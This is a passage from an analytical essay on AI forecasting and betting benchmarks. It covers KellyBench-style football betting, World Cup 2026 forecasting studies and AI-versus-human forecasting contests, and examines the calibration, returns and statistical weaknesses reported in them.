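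Better-calibrated probabilities wouldn't have prevented that bet. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to size bets by the Kelly criterion but never used it when betting, and in nine it had no principled way of setting its stakes.

GLM-5 came closer to learning about its own calibration. In one run it wrote three critiques of its betting, and in each it correctly attributed its losses to its program's fixed 25% chance of a draw and exaggerated home advantage. With about £44,200 left, it noted, "Predicted 40% home wins only won ~30%." Performance feedback of this kind helped people in the experiments Stone and Opel describe. GLM-5 produced it unprompted but didn't fix the program.

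An agent's instructions can contribute to this kind of gap between its judgment and its bets. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that its program's apparent advantage on a Burnley match was implausible, given Burnley's players, but followed the program anyway. The instructions had told the agents to follow a rule-based strategy instead of their intuition, under threat of being banned from betting and losing their money.

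The rule existed because the training data ran past the end of the season, so the models could have seen the results. GPT-5.4 wrote at one point that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, and then bet as its program recommended. Leaked results should have helped the agents win money, so they can't explain the losses. The losses are limited evidence about the models' own judgment, though, because under the rule the probabilities came from statistical programs that the models wrote.

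### Did adapting to results help?

Runs in which the agent kept refitting its programs and revising its strategy lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for partly adaptive runs and 70.0% for static ones. This looks like strong evidence that using feedback helps.

However, the fully adaptive runs included one by GPT-5.4 and two by Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that did best across all runs, adaptive or not, with losses of 7.9% and 11.2%. The adaptive runs therefore did about as well as one would expect from the models that produced them. Poor results may also limit adaptation, since an agent that goes bankrupt in October has little time to adapt. A better test would use one model and prevent it from updating in a randomly chosen half of its runs.

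The paper is also inconsistent about how often agents fitted their statistical models once and never updated them. They did so in most runs according to the text, but in only seven of 25 according to the table of failures.

One Opus run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses, but didn't change its probabilities. Another concluded from its results that its model couldn't beat the odds, and changed its probabilities by switching to a model that blended goal statistics with the market's probabilities.

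Good advice may have helped the agents more than seeing results did. Grady and colleagues asked people with experience at betting funds to write a 52-point list of what a sophisticated strategy includes, such as correcting for lucky findings in past data. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 that could read the list lost only 0.7% on average. Access to a library of more than 30 research papers did not bring a similar improvement.

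A profit was possible that season, but not easy. A person with two years' experience building football models spent a week on the task and made 5.1% from 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by that person's own probabilities, so one profitable season doesn't prove skill. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%.

### Four assistants at the 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) followed four assistants, using somewhat newer models, through all 104 matches. About a day before each match, when no result could have leaked, the assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes, and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money. Afterwards it learned the score and wrote a short reflection on its forecast. Each assistant's forecasts and reflections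 formed one long conversation.

The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, so giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. ECE covers only the outcome the assistant thought most likely.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | Return on bets | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.116 | −18.1% | 58% |
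| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.111 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.068 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.097 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | | | |

The market's Brier score was at least as good as every assistant's, but not clearly better. Its lead over Claude was 0.0017, and the difference between an assistant's score and the market's over 104 matches has a standard error of about 0.008 if their probabilities typically differ by five percentage points. By log loss, Claude and Grok were slightly ahead of the market.

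The assistants mostly repeated the market's view. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and all four rated the same outcome most likely in 92% of matches. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found the same with six models at the same tournament. Those models were right 63.9% of the time, no more often than the bookmaker's favourite. A majority vote did not improve accuracy, because the models agreed with one another far more often than they were right.

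All four of Ding and colleagues' assistants were underconfident, whereas most tests of language models find overconfidence. If all the errors were in that direction, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of 57%. With 104 matches, the standard error on the accuracy is between four and five points, so an 11-point gap would be unlikely if the matches were independent and ChatGPT's probabilities were right. The other three assistants add little evidence because they made nearly the same forecasts.

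But the market was underconfident too. Favourites with an implied chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. Only the heaviest favourites, at about 81%, won as often as expected. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041. At these odds, that strategy would normally lose about $500 because of the bookmaker's margin, so the result was roughly two standard deviations better than expected. Football betting markets are usually much better calibrated than this, so the most likely explanation is that favourites were lucky in this tournament, which made every forecaster who followed the odds look too cautious.

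The ranking by ECE is fragile for the same reason. Gemini had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. If all the calibration errors were underconfidence, Gemini and Grok had the same average confidence, 58.6%, and Gemini's ECE was lower only because it got three more matches wrong, which brought its accuracy down toward its confidence.

Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, report confidence figures that point the other way. Ten assistants forecast the whole tournament once, before it began. On the 72 group matches, their average confidence was 66.7%, and they predicted the right outcome 59.7% of the time. All ten were more confident than accurate, though GPT-5.5 only barely. Shianifar and Faiud warn that this isn't a full calibration analysis, because each assistant gave a single confidence for the scoreline it picked. If those figures referred to the chance of that exact score,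 the assistants were far more overconfident, since they got the score right in only about one match in ten.

Two groups of assistants thus erred in opposite directions at the same tournament. One group gave a probability for each outcome a day before the match, when the odds were available, and the other gave one number for a chosen score weeks earlier. The way researchers ask for confidence, and the evidence at hand, may matter as much here as any general tendency of the models. (Shianifar and Faiud also found no correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but the models all got between 42 and 46 matches right, so there was hardly any difference in accuracy for confidence to reflect.)

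### Profits from favourites

The assistants' returns differ much more than their forecasts do, mainly because they bet on different things. Grok bet on every match and nearly always backed the favourite. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the favourite, on outcomes it thought the market underrated.

The Kelly rule bases a stake on how far the bettor's probability is above the price, not on how confident the bettor is. Ding and colleagues call Grok's staking "Kelly-like" because it staked more when it was more confident. Its stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence but only 0.13 with its claimed advantage over the market. Claude, which put more money on unlikely outcomes that looked underpriced, was closer to the Kelly rule in this respect.

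Claude's approach was right only if its disagreements with the market were justified, and its loss gives some reason to doubt that they were. But with 73 bets at fairly long odds, the standard error of its return is at least 14 percentage points. A bettor with no skill would expect to lose about 5% to the margin, so a loss of 18% is within the range of bad luck, particularly at a tournament where favourites did so well. Grok's profit of 10.3% is about the same as the 10.0% from backing every favourite.

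### Did the forecasts improve as results came in?

If the assistants learned from their results, they should have improved relative to the market between the group stage and the knockout rounds. Comparing them with the market accounts for the knockout matches turning out to be easier to predict. The table shows each assistant's Brier score minus the market's, so a negative number means the assistant did better.

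| | Group stage (72 matches) | Knockout rounds (32 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.003 | −0.003 |
| ChatGPT | +0.007 | −0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.001 | +0.046 |
| Grok | +0.005 | −0.006 |

Three assistants went from slightly behind the market to slightly ahead of it, but these changes are about 0.01 or less, while the standard error for 32 matches is around 0.015. The paper's appendix says that the market led again in the knockout rounds, but its own figures contradict this. Gemini became clearly worse. The data show no sign that five weeks of results made the assistants better forecasters, though with so few matches, even a useful improvement could have gone unnoticed. The Brier score also can't isolate a change in calibration.

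The reflections may not have helped much. When the outcome it had rated most likely didn't happen, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time. ChatGPT did so only 36% of the time and usually chose "partially correct" instead. A single failure to win doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, though Ding and colleagues treat the difference between the models as one of honesty. Asking after every match whether the forecast was correct encourages a model to explain single results, and the researchers never asked the models to compare their probabilities with all the results so far.

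The models did respond to evidence about a match in progress. In *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), three models updated their forecasts every few minutes during play. The outcome that GPT-5.4 rated likeliest was correct 55% of the time just before a goal and 77% just after. The other two models improved from about 65% to 79%. This improvement isn't very impressive, because a goal makes any match easier to predict. A model can also see directly from the score which team is now likelier to win, whereas to learn from a season of lost bets it has to work out which of its own habits is at fault.

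### How good AI forecasters have become

The betting tests can understate how well AI systems forecast, because they compare the systems with efficient markets and, in KellyBench, charge them a 5.3% margin. The systems look better in contests against people.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be as large as six points in either direction, but not 20.

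Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so the near-tie depends on the best bots and is weak evidence about the typical one.

Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the superforecasters' predictions are two years old and concern different questions from those the AI systems now answer. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is fair, though it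 applies much less to the Metaculus contest. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, one of the firms that build forecasting bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places in a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems.

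These scores don't separate calibration from discrimination. They are also a poor test of training on outcomes, because the specialised systems are usually ordinary leading models inside a program that guides them through a long search for evidence. Only some developers also train the model itself on resolved questions.

Some of the firms behind these systems report large trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander relays two founders' claims about their own companies. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other said FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rises, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes the founders, but his essay includes no trading records.

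The Kalshi claim, which requires the money to grow about 57,000-fold, is more plausible than it sounds. A calibrated Kelly bettor who finds contracts priced at 50% with a true chance of 60%, and reinvests all winnings, would typically get there after about 550 bets. An AI system can look at hundreds of markets a week, so it could find that many mispriced contracts if enough of them exist. But they do run out. Alexander asked whether the founder could repeat the feat and was told no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's AIs were competing for the rest.

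Even if the profits are real, they're weak evidence of general calibration. A system can make money by being right about a few hundred neglected contracts while its other probabilities are no better than the market's, and speed helps it trade those contracts before anyone else does. The claims also come from a selected group, since founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them at conferences. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was about 40th partway through the summer Cup, which shows how much a ranking can change over a few dozen questions.
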